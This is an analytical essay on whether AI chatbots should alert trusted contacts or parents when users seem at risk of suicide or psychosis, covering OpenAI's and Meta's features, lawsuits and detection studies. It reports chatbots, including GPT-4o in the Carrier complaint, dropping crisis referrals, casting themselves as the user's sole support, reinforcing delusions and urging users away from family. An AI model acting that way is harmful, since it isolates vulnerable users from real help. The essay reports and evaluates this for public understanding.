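# Should AI assistants alert a trusted contact when a user is at risk?

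## What a trusted contact is and which users are at risk

A trusted contact is a person whom the user of an online service names in advance, and to whom the company may send a message, called a safety alert, if the user later seems to be in danger. Most people would pick a friend, a relative or a caregiver. This is like naming an emergency contact at a doctor's office, except that the process starts with software scanning the user's conversations. Adults who use ChatGPT have had the option since May 2026, as OpenAI announced in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

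Most of the large chatbots already answer talk of suicide with a helpline number, such as 988 in the United States. Unlike an alert to a trusted contact, this informs nobody else unless the user calls the number. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, point out that a referral to 988 is not a safety plan, which is a document that a patient and a clinician write together, listing warning signs, ways of coping, people to turn to and steps to keep lethal means out of reach. They also cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which a "warm handoff", where one provider personally connects the patient to the next, worked much better than an electronic referral. An alert to a trusted contact falls between these two kinds of referral, since a person does get in touch with the user, but usually one without training.

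Alerting a child's parent differs from alerting an adult's trusted contact. A parent has authority over the child whether or not the child wants it, while a trusted contact has only the role that the adult chose to give them.

Unlike a friend, police and ambulance crews can in some circumstances take a person to hospital against that person's will. Helpline staff sometimes call the police when they judge the danger imminent, a step known as "active rescue". According to Saltz and Leibowicz, some people avoid helplines because of this, and members of minority groups at higher risk of police violence have particular reason to. Naming a trusted contact seems gentler, but the user still accepts some chance that the contact will call the police. In *Being someone's trusted contact*, OpenAI asks contacts to check in, listen and help find further support, and to call emergency services if they believe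 the person is in immediate danger.

### Who is at risk

An at-risk user here means someone with a raised chance of suicide, self-harm, psychosis or mania, with or without a diagnosis. Diagnosis would be a poor criterion because, by some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. Psychosis alters thinking, belief and perception, often so much that a person loses touch with what others take to be real. Mania brings grandiose ideas, more energy and less need for sleep, according to Healthdirect, as cited in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. People can self-harm without wanting to die, and clinicians treat self-harm as a distinct behaviour, but it raises the risk of later suicide.

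The strongest predictor of suicide is a person's past behavior, especially earlier attempts and self-harm. An AI assistant usually has no access to that history. In the conversation, the user may talk about suicide explicitly or only hint at it, for example by mentioning being a burden on everyone. Risk also changes. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a range from self-harm as relief from pain, through a passive wish to be dead, to planning, intent and an attempt, and people move along it in both directions, sometimes within one conversation.

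Even specialists predict suicide poorly. The primer quotes an estimate by Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. It is fairer to judge alerts by precision, the share that concern someone who really is in the state the alert describes, because nearly all alerts would be wrong as forecasts of death. If a friend gets an alert that someone may be in a suicidal crisis, then calls and finds that they are, the alert was correct whatever happens afterwards.

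### How many users show signs of crisis

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). At 800 million users, those percentages equal about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

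ChatGPT had since grown to more than 1.2 billion weekly users by early December 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that relays a Bloomberg report. At the same rates, that would mean 1.8 million and 840,000 people, but there is no good reason to assume the rates have stayed the same. Both the models and the people using them have changed, and OpenAI warned from the start that its estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods developed.

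Even if these numbers are several times too high, a very large number of people tell a chatbot about a crisis every week. The numbers don't establish much beyond that. They count signs in text, with no clinical interview to confirm them. One user can show several kinds of sign, so adding the groups together counts some people more than once. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 doesn't give a yearly total, because the same people may return week after week. The figures also don't show whether chatbots cause crises, since 800 million people would include many in crisis even if chatbots did no harm.

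False positives are a further difficulty for alerts. OpenAI acknowledged a tradeoff between precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that a system detects, and said that useful recall means tolerating some false positives. When a condition is rare, false positives can easily outnumber correct flags. Suppose, generously, that a hypothetical detector catches 99% of users in a suicidal crisis and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. Among a million weekly users, at a rate of 0.15%, 1,500 are in crisis and the detector finds 1,485 of them. It also flags about 9,985 of the 998,500 who are not, so precision is about 13%. At the 0.07% rate for psychosis and mania, it is about 6.5%. For half of the suicide flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 670 users who are not in crisis.

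The same arithmetic applies to the published estimates, because they also depend on detection. When it published them, OpenAI did not explain whether it had corrected them for false positives. Some of the 1.2 million may therefore never have been in danger, and others who were in danger may not have been counted.

### AI-associated delusions

Discussions of what the press calls "AI psychosis" often cite the 0.07% figure, but it covers more than AI-associated delusions, which are fixed false beliefs that arise or strengthen during sustained conversations with an AI system. It could include someone whose psychosis began years before ChatGPT existed and who mentions it to the chatbot.

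People have long had delusions about radio, television and satellites, but a television doesn't reply to the viewer. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) suggests as a working hypothesis that users build the newer delusions together with the chatbot, which adopts their wording, produces material fitted to their lives and agrees where a friend might object. The paper adopts an existing distinction between a chatbot as an "amplifier", which worsens an existing illness, and as a "catalyst", when symptoms appear in someone previously healthy. It cites a media report about a 47-year-old man with no history of mental illness who spent more than 300 hours in conversation with a chatbot.

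Nobody knows how common chatbot-related delusions are. In *Delusions by design?*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 15 cases and found three recurring patterns: spiritual or messianic revelations, belief in a sentient or godlike AI, and romantic attachment to it. They judged that the evidence pointed to chatbots reinforcing delusional beliefs, but did not show them causing schizophrenia from nothing. So few cases, drawn partly from the press, can't settle whether chatbots can cause it.

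In these reports, some chatbots allegedly advised users to see less of their family and friends. In one case that Augustin and colleagues describe, a user's mother reacted angrily when he switched off a printer they shared, and the chatbot reportedly likened her response to that of someone "protecting a surveillance asset". The person best placed to receive an alert may therefore already be part of the user's delusion when it is sent.

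### What people can recognise about their own state

People in a suicidal crisis often know they are in one, and they may hide it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. People in such a crisis more often misjudge how others feel about them. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the psychologist Jennifer Lockman says that people who are seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. An alert might bring help that this belief keeps them from seeking, but it would also disclose something they had deliberately kept private.

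Psychosis can leave people unaware that they are ill. Psychiatrists call this awareness clinical insight, a term that also covers recognizing one's strange experiences as symptoms and recognizing the need for treatment. About 50 to 80% of patients with schizophrenia lack insight to some degree, from as early as the first episode, according to the review *Clinical and cognitive insight in schizophrenia*. There is less evidence for mania. Abdelhamid, Nokrou and colleagues (2023), in *Insight, symptom severity and medication adherence in bipolar disorder*, note that manic episodes and psychotic symptoms both seem to be associated with reduced insight. Chang and Huang (2025), in *Factors Associated With Insight Toward Illness in Patients With Bipolar Disorder*, studied 52 inpatients during manic episodes and found better insight in those who were older and had been ill for longer. If this holds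 more widely, people in a first episode are the least likely to recognize that they are becoming ill, and also the least likely to have named a trusted contact.

However, *Cognitive insight and introspective accuracy in individuals with bipolar disorder* notes that researchers have linked greater insight, in the sense of being able to question one's own beliefs, with more suicidality in schizophrenia. The findings in bipolar disorder are mixed. So the same person can go through both kinds of crisis, one after the other, and a design that suits one may work poorly for the other.

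Poor insight also doesn't establish that someone lacks decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* used hospital records and reports that assessors found capacity lacking in 69.0% of the admissions they assessed for bipolar disorder, 67.1% for schizophrenia and 52.6% for depression and neurotic disorders. But staff had documented an assessment for only 11.8%, 14.0% and 6.5% of admissions in these groups, respectively, presumably often because they already doubted the patient's capacity. A systematic review of 37 studies, summarised in *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients*, found that a median of 71% of psychiatric patients had capacity for treatment decisions. A company can't infer from a diagnosis, still less from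 a few odd messages, that a user has lost the ability to decide who should know.

### The choices every design makes

If users name the trusted contact themselves, the timing matters. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, whose organisation runs peer support groups for people with suicidal thoughts, told NPR that members wanted to set up a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Lockman doubted that a chatbot could replace a trained clinician in helping a patient decide whom to choose.

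In March 2026, before the details of ChatGPT's trusted contact feature were public, Futurism asked whether signs of mania or delusion would trigger an alert, or only an explicit intention to do harm. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the feature currently covers suicide, which leaves out psychosis and mania as such. A broader trigger would reach more people but probably produce more false alarms, given the arithmetic above. A personalized trigger could use a relapse signature, the particular set of early changes that precedes one person's episodes.

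A company can let software decide whether to send an alert, or it can have a person read the conversation first. Human review should remove some false positives, but it takes time and lets a stranger read something very private. Experts also don't always agree. When clinicians graded chatbot replies for OpenAI, a somewhat different task, they agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time.

An alert could include anything from a request to get in touch to a full transcript. ChatGPT's version gives only the general reason for the alert. This keeps the conversation private, but the contact has to guess how serious the situation is, and even the general reason reveals a lot to a relative who had no idea anything was wrong.

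A company must also decide whether to warn the user before alerting the contact. A warning is honest and gives the user a chance to reach out to the contact first, but it may also discourage people from talking to the chatbot. Futurism observed that some users confide in a chatbot because they don't want another person to know.

Finally, someone must be able to cancel the arrangement. ChatGPT users can remove their contact at any time, and contacts can also withdraw, although requests made through customer support may take up to a week to process, according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*. An unrestricted right to cancel protects a user who has fallen out with the contact, but it also lets a person in a manic episode, who feels better than ever, cancel the arrangement just before it is needed. Psychiatric advance directives, documents in which people state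 while well how they want to be treated in a later crisis, have the same problem.

### Three questions for the evidence

Whether trusted-contact alerts are worth having depends partly on whether they are sent for the right users. This covers both precision, the share of alerts that concern someone in danger, and the users in danger for whom no alert is sent, either because the system missed the signs or because they never named a contact.

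Another question is whether the contact's response helps. An accurate alert can go to someone who is asleep, panics, or responds angrily. Counting the alerts sent doesn't show whether they helped, so evaluations need to track what happens to the user afterwards.

A user's consent to a trusted contact may not be real. The user may agree without understanding what the company will disclose, in a state of mind they would later disown, or because the contact insisted. In a relationship of coercive control, where one person dominates another through monitoring, threats and restriction, the partner who demands to be the trusted contact may be the person putting the user at risk.

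## ChatGPT's Trusted Contact for adults

OpenAI began discussing alerts for adults in August 2025, the same month that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI described two options. Users might get a button for messaging or calling a saved contact, with suggested wording, or they might opt in to having ChatGPT contact someone for them in severe cases. A person in crisis would still have to press the button, whereas users could opt in earlier, when they are presumably calmer. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's safety systems lead, seems to have had the button in mind when he told Platformer that the company was exploring how to make it "low-friction to actually message an emergency contact".

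At that time OpenAI did not refer users at risk of self-harm to the police, citing their privacy, but it might refer users who threatened others. If an adult described a suicide plan to ChatGPT, it would give them a helpline number, and OpenAI would not tell anyone outside the company.

OpenAI announced the feature on February 27, 2026, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). In the same post, it reported that a California court had combined multiple mental health lawsuits about ChatGPT into one proceeding. Futurism counted at least thirteen such suits at the time. In its posts, OpenAI doesn't present the feature as a response to litigation, and it had been considering the feature since the previous summer, but the lawsuits must have added to the pressure.

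### The Carrier case

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025. Her mother, Kristie Carrier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on June 11, 2026. The account below comes from allegations, not findings, in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Kristie Carrier's lawyers chose which parts of the chats to quote.

Carrier started using ChatGPT in November 2023 for technical problems. In March 2024 she asked it how to deal with suicidal thoughts, and it encouraged her to talk to someone she trusted, call a helpline, consider therapy and make a safety plan. Her mother's lawyers call that reply appropriate, but they allege that the replies got worse after OpenAI introduced GPT-4o and then updated it in ways that made it more agreeable. They also say the company built the model to keep users engaged.

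By the summer of 2025 Carrier was telling GPT-4o that she was thinking of killing herself. On July 1, the day before she died, she wrote that she had wanted to attempt suicide the previous day. When GPT-4o suggested a crisis line, she answered that crisis lines only hang up on people or call the police. It then dropped the suggestion and told her that calling one could "feel downright dangerous". The complaint acknowledges that GPT-4o also gave her a crisis number and urged her to reach out to someone, but alleges that it kept inviting her to go on talking to it.

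According to the lawsuit, as described in *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, a Reuters story published by KSL, Carrier told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times, and OpenAI's systems never flagged the conversations for human review. OpenAI did not immediately reply to Reuters. In its February post, it said of these lawsuits in general that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances and that people should reserve judgment until the facts emerge in court.

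One of the mother's grievances is that OpenAI never notified the family. In July 2025 the company had no feature that let an adult ask for this. It is hard to know whether Trusted Contact would have changed anything. The messages quoted in the complaint are so explicit that the system would probably have detected the risk, but much would have depended on whom Carrier had named. Her mother lived in another province. Her partner, with whom she had just argued, was at the centre of her distress, but also called the police to check on her, too late. On the last day, a friend who knew Carrier was having a difficult time set out to visit, and Carrier told the friend not to come. An alert might have shown this friend that the danger was much greater than it seemed, but only if Carrier had chosen that friend in advance.

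In the lawsuit, Kristie Carrier seeks damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to automatically end conversations about self-harm and display warnings about its platform, KSL reports. Ending a conversation would prevent further harmful replies, but it would leave the user alone without alerting anyone.

### From invitation to alert

OpenAI launched Trusted Contact on May 7, 2026, extending to adult users the alerts it already sent to parents of teenagers. To set it up, a user enters one adult's name, email address and preferably phone number in the settings, then ticks a consent box. The contact must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea. Users can't add a second person, so there is no backup if the contact is asleep or on a flight. The feature works only on personal accounts, not in the shared workspaces that OpenAI sells to businesses and universities.

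ChatGPT then sends the contact an invitation that explains the role, and the feature becomes active only if the contact accepts within a week. The contact doesn't need a ChatGPT account. If the contact declines or doesn't respond in time, OpenAI tells the user, who can choose someone else. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* recommends talking to the person first and suggests wording such as "I want to make sure this feels okay for both of us."

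Once the feature is active, software looks for talk of suicide that seems to indicate a serious safety concern. If it finds any, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to reach out to the contact first. According to OpenAI, a person reviews the conversation only after the user has received this warning, so the user should always have notice before the contact gets an alert.

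A small team of specially trained people reviews the flagged conversation, which OpenAI says it aims to do in under an hour. The launch post gives no figures on how often the team meets this target. An hour is quick for a human review of sensitive text, but it could be far too slow for someone in immediate danger. OpenAI tells users that the feature is not an emergency service and that they should not rely on it alone.

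If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a brief message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. OpenAI's sample names the user, says they discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and asks the contact to reach out. It includes nothing from the chat itself. It warns that the system may have misread the conversation and reassures contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe.

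OpenAI's guidance for contacts partly makes up for the missing detail. OpenAI advises them to ask plainly whether the person is thinking of ending their life, because research shows that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts. It also tells contacts not to use guilt, for instance by describing how much a death would hurt them, and to try another trusted person if they can't reach the user. The advice is sensible, but a frightened relative has to find, read and follow it within minutes.

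OpenAI worked on the feature with the American Psychological Association, whose chief executive, Arthur Evans, points out in the launch post that social connection protects people in distress. That is evidence for the value of having people to rely on, but it doesn't show that a message from a company will bring their support at the right moment. The launch post contains no data on what happened to users after an alert.

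### Which conversations count, and whether a user can stop an alert

OpenAI has described what triggers an alert in two ways. Its launch post refers to users who may have discussed harming themselves, while its later help page refers only to suicide. Someone who self-harms without wanting to die might set off an alert under the launch wording but not the later one. OpenAI doesn't explain on either page whether it narrowed the rule or only changed the wording.

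Neither page lists psychosis or mania as a trigger. The February announcement promised notifications when users "may need additional support", which could have covered both. OpenAI knew of the problem, because its August 2025 post described a user who feels invincible after two nights without sleep and believes they can drive around the clock. At the time, OpenAI was working on an update so that ChatGPT would bring such a user back to reality and recommend rest. But a trusted contact would not be notified unless the user also talked about suicide, even though a friend could do much more than a chatbot to keep them from driving.

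A user who sees the warning and regrets signing up can remove the contact in the settings, as OpenAI allows at any time. OpenAI doesn't explain in its help pages whether this stops an alert that reviewers are already considering. If it does, anyone who wants to be left alone may have up to an hour to cancel; otherwise, users have less control than they would reasonably expect when they care about it most. OpenAI could clarify this in one sentence, and people need to know the answer when deciding whether to enrol.

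A user can't remove a contact secretly, because ChatGPT sends that person a short notice. A perceptive friend might see it as a reason to call. But the notice doesn't reveal much, since a contact may also be removed for being under age, or because the user has to remove them and send a new invitation to correct a phone number.

Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, told NPR that nothing stops a person from avoiding the feature by using a different account with no trusted contact. The feature can therefore do little for someone determined to hide that they are at risk, though it can help people who are ambivalent about others knowing.

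### How well assistants recognise suicide risk

An alert depends on software detecting the danger. The available independent tests cover chatbots' replies, but OpenAI may use different software to monitor conversations, so the tests are only a rough guide to how well its alerts work.

Chatbots consistently recommend outside help when users explicitly disclose suicidal thoughts. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. Each opened with a disclosure, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. Every chatbot recommended outside help in every conversation, and 99.7% of the conversations included that recommendation in the first reply.

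The simulated user then refused help up to ten times, and the chatbots varied widely in how long they kept recommending it. Gemini 3.7 Flash persisted through 9.94 refusals on average. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped almost at once, averaging 0.01, though the Claude models still asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. In both OpenAI model lines compared, the newer version persisted about half as long as the older one. Chatbots that stopped sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was keeping the user from seeking it.

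This resembles what Kristie Carrier alleges happened when her daughter rejected crisis lines. Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add, so ChatGPT itself may behave differently. They also point out that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be, and repeating a phone number ten times may not help. Still, the study supports the basic idea of a trusted contact. A referral works only if the user accepts it during a crisis, and many won't, whereas an alert relies on a decision the user made earlier.

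Chatbots respond much worse when people reveal distress gradually. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three community mental health support workers on nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, a user mentions five worrying details while asking for help with everyday tasks such as cooking or replying to a friend. The researchers either put the details in one message or spread them across a 21-turn conversation. They then compared the chatbots' replies with what the support workers thought an assistant should do, which ranged from gently suggesting support to pausing the task.

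GPT-5.5 and three models from other companies met the standard in 26 to 59% of conversations when the details came together, but in only 3 to 6% when they were spread out. Two Claude models did far better, at 68 to 97% and 59 to 87% respectively. The results suggest that a user who never states an intention outright could easily go unnoticed, although none of the details amounted to a crisis on its own, and a system for suicide alerts might be right to send nothing in many of these cases. This agrees with other research that Peart and colleagues review, including a study in which DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones.

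A week after launching Trusted Contact, OpenAI described "safety summaries" in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A model writes these short notes about earlier signs of danger, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time so that ChatGPT can take them into account in later chats. In the company's internal tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. The post doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The tests also measured only ChatGPT's replies, and the post doesn't show how often the system would raise a false alarm or miss a real crisis.

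Scores depend heavily on the test. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reported that GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of more than 1,000 challenging mental health conversations. The later GPT-5.5 did far worse in the Oxford scenarios, although the two results aren't directly comparable. Anyone citing a high score should explain how the simulated users revealed their distress.

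### How many alerts would be false

OpenAI's posts about Trusted Contact give no error rates, so this example uses invented ones. If OpenAI's 0.15% estimate holds for a million enrolled users, 1,500 of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. A detector that catches 90% of them flags 1,350. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 998,500 users, or about 4,990 people, only 21% of its flags are correct.

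Then the reviewers read the flagged conversations. Suppose they pass 95% of the true flags, about 1,280, and 10% of the false ones, about 500. Precision rises to about 72%. Human review could therefore make most alerts correct even though most of the software's flags are wrong, which is a strong reason to have it despite the loss of privacy. Together, the software and the reviewers would miss about 220 of the 1,500.

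These results are sensitive to the assumptions:

| Invented scenario, per million enrolled users a week | Flags to review | Precision before review | Alerts sent | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 6,300 | 21% | 1,800 | 72% |
| Reviewers pass 30% of false flags, not 10% | 6,300 | 21% | 2,800 | 46% |
| Detector wrongly flags 2% of other users, not 0.5% | 21,300 | 6% | 3,300 | 39% |
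| 1.5% of enrolled users show explicit signs, not 0.15% | 18,400 | 73% | 13,300 | 96% |

The last row may be the most important. If people who know they are prone to suicidal crises are much more likely to enrol, a far larger share of alerts will be correct than the figures for all ChatGPT users suggest. If OpenAI instead persuades everyone to name a trusted contact, as people name emergency contacts, more users in crisis will have one, but a larger share of alerts will be false.

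The example is optimistic in assuming that reviewers reject 90% of the false flags, because conversations that software wrongly flags, such as dark jokes or drafts of a novel, may also be hard for people to judge. In the basic example, reviewers would also get about 38 flags an hour for every million enrolled users. With ten million enrolled, they would get about 380 an hour, day and night, and a team hurrying to meet a one-hour target might let more false flags through.

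A flag counts as correct here only in the sense that the conversation contains explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Far fewer than 72% of the alerts would correctly predict an attempt, and the 1,500 don't include people who attempt suicide without having mentioned it to a chatbot.

Professionals also struggle with such forecasts. Peart and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at the final contact. Later attempts would also be a misleading way to grade alerts. If a friend responds to an alert and prevents an attempt, the alert would look like a false alarm.

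### Finding the feature and signing up

Trusted Contact can't help people who never enrol. In September 2026, four months after the launch, NPR tested how ChatGPT tells users about the feature. The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, already used ChatGPT and had never seen it mentioned. Neither had her editor or several other users they asked. A colleague who had never used the chatbot then created an account and saw no mention of it during the process. When she asked about it directly in voice mode, ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of another app, and it acknowledged the feature only after Chatterjee insisted.

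OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that Trusted Contact wasn't yet available in voice mode and that the company was working on it. In text chats, she said, ChatGPT may suggest setting up a contact when it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress. That is late to set one up, because the feature doesn't protect the user until the contact accepts. Wilcox told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

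Raila said the feature had seen "good adoption", but OpenAI gave NPR no numbers in August or September. ChatGPT already had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so "good adoption" could mean almost any number of people. If 5% of users enrolled, and they were no more likely than others to be in crisis, then at the invented error rates above, only about 4% of all users showing explicit signs would trigger an alert, and a perfect detector would raise that to at most 5%.

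There is some evidence that people at risk want such a feature. In 2026, Ursula Whiteside's suicide prevention nonprofit, Now Matters Now, held focus groups with people who had lived with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts. Whiteside told NPR that participants wanted to set up a contact in advance, someone "they could reach out to" when the thoughts became overwhelming. This sounds closer to the button OpenAI considered in 2025 than to an alert the company sends. The participants also belonged to peer support groups, so they had already learned to talk about suicide with other people. Whiteside tried the setup and found it simple, though she thought it might have been harder if she had been very upset.

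Jennifer Lockman expects people who have never told anyone to be more reluctant when a chatbot suggests adding a contact, because they feel like a burden. To enrol, they have to ask a friend for help and then wait up to a week for an answer. Wilcox worries that if the friend doesn't accept, the added strain could make the user feel worse. OpenAI advises users to talk to the person first, which should make this less likely but also makes signing up harder for those who are ashamed. Even so, Lockman sees the feature as another chance for human connection.

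Wilcox called Trusted Contact "a small step in the right direction" that leaves the responsibility with the user. She would rather have a trained person join the conversation and ask what is going on. This would reach people who have no trusted contact and spare untrained friends a difficult task. But it would need many trained staff and bring a stranger into a chat that the user thought was private.

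### Whether users will stop confiding

When the feature launched, NDTV warned that people may hide their thoughts from ChatGPT too if they know it might tell a parent or spouse. Samir Parikh, who directs mental health at Fortis Healthcare in India, told the broadcaster that a therapist clearly understands when and how to involve someone else, ideally always with the patient's consent. He doubts that AI has this discretion.

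People probably speak more openly when they believe no one is listening. Peart and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants spoke to a virtual interviewer. Those who believed it was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves, and showed sadness more intensely, than those who believed a person was involved. Trusted Contact involves two people, a reviewer and the contact. Peart and colleagues also cite a survey for Mental Health UK in which 24% of people who used chatbots for their mental health gave discomfort about talking to friends or family as a reason.

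Enrolment is voluntary, so someone who wants to confide in ChatGPT without involving a friend can leave the setting off. This is a good answer if people understand how the feature works, but they may not. NDTV compared ChatGPT to a "mandatory reporter", a term for professionals whom the law obliges to report certain dangers, although the feature is optional. A user who gets that impression may become more guarded even without enrolling.

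Voluntary enrolment also doesn't ensure that enrolled users stay candid with ChatGPT. Someone may sign up in good faith and, months later, badly want nobody to know. Users also learn from each warning roughly which statements trigger one, and can then soften their wording or switch to another account or chatbot. If they do, ChatGPT is also less likely to offer them a helpline number, so the alert feature would leave them less protected than they were without it. OpenAI could reduce this risk by letting enrolled users pause alerts openly, but a pause would be as easy to misuse as removing the contact.

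However, less confiding in chatbots may not always be bad. Laura Reiley, Sophie Rottenberg's mother, told NPR that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would likely have reached her friends, therapist or parents, though nobody can check this. In the Mental Health UK survey, 20% of users said a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible crisis, while 9% said one had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. Talking privately to a chatbot may keep some people safe, but others may do it instead of talking to someone who could help.

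The worry that users will start hiding suicidal thoughts seems serious enough to test, and OpenAI is well placed to do so. It could compare how often the same users disclose such thoughts before and after they enrol, and before and after their first warning. But a fall in disclosures could mean either that users were getting better or that they had learned to keep quiet, so researchers would have to ask them which it was.

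## Alerts to parents of teenagers

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's alerts to parents of teenagers in September 2025, seven months before it let adults name a trusted contact. Meta followed in 2026. Both companies' chatbot alerts work much like Trusted Contact, except that the message goes to a parent instead of someone the teenager chose.

### ChatGPT's alerts

Users aged 13 to 17 can link their account to a parent's or guardian's. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. A teenager can link to only one parent, so if the parents live apart, only one of them hears from OpenAI.

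Alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked. At launch, software looked for signs that a teenager might be thinking about self-harm, according to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of OpenAI's announcement. A small, specially trained team then reviewed the case, and OpenAI contacted the parent if there were signs of "acute distress".

OpenAI has since widened the triggers for alerts to parents, whereas Trusted Contact covers only suicide. In July 2026 it began telling parents when it bans a linked account over violent activity, though it says the alerts aren't meant to apply to fiction, gaming or general anger. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, reviewers now also alert parents to behaviors that may be associated with disordered eating. An eating disorder usually develops over weeks or months, so an alert about one can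 be useful even if it arrives late.

The parent receives a brief description of the type of concern and, where available, links to support. OpenAI doesn't include any of the conversation, and its support staff can't provide a transcript to a parent who asks for one.

Adults get a warning before an alert is sent, but OpenAI describes no similar warning for teenagers. This is odd, because OpenAI had promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that expert advice would help the feature "support trust between parents and teens". A teenager who first learns of an alert from a worried parent may well feel betrayed.

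Teenagers can unlink their account from their parent's, as Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) noted at the launch. OpenAI then notifies the parent, and the alerts stop. The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the user as 18 or older. After that, nobody gets an alert unless the user sets up Trusted Contact.

### Meta's alerts

Meta started with searches on Instagram, announcing in *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) that it would notify parents if their teenager repeatedly tried to search for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short period. Instagram already blocked such searches and showed helplines instead. Parents learn about the searches and can open expert advice on how to raise the subject. The alerts go only to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, and Meta notified both parents and teenagers before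 introducing them. They became available worldwide in August 2026.

Instagram announced its alerts to parents while two trials over harm to children on Meta's platforms were under way (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram says it will notify parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for terms*). By July, Meta had lost two such trials and was appealing both (The Next Web, 2026, *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with its AI*).

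That month Meta extended the alerts to conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*, a dedicated AI model looks for clear references to self-harm, including subtle ones, and a person reviews every flagged chat before an alert goes out. Parents don't see the message that caused the alert. But they can see the general topics their teenager has discussed with Meta AI over the past seven days (ConnectSafely, *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk*, 2026), so they may be able to guess more than the alert reveals.

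The chatbot alerts started in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and the rest of the world is due to follow by the end of 2026. Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services. It doesn't explain in its announcement whether the teenager learns that an alert has gone out, or whether leaving supervision would stop an alert that reviewers are already considering.

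### Sending ambiguous cases to the parent

If Meta's reviewers can't tell what a teenager meant, Meta alerts the parent, accepting that some parents will get an alert when there is no real cause for concern. When OpenAI launched its own alerts, it also argued that alerting a parent is better than staying silent, but it limited that argument to cases where reviewers see signs of acute distress.

Meta's rule makes sense if an alert does more good than harm on average. Let B be the good done by alerting the parent of a teenager who is in danger, C the harm done by alerting the parent of one who isn't, and p the chance that the teenager is in danger. An alert does more good than harm on average when p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p > C ÷ (B + C). If a correct alert does nine times as much good as a false one does harm, Meta should send an alert whenever the chance of danger is above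 10%. Almost nine out of ten alerts sent just above that threshold would be false, but sending them would still do more good than harm on average.

But B and C aren't fixed. Meta warned in February that too many unnecessary alerts "could make the notifications less useful overall", which is why it waits for several searches before telling a parent. Suppose a parent responds only half as well to a real alert after a few false alarms. B is then 4.5 times C instead of nine times, and the threshold rises from 10% to about 18%. So a rule that looks right for each alert on its own can still produce too many alerts. If the parent would respond with violence, B may be negative, in which case no chance of danger is high enough to justify an alert.

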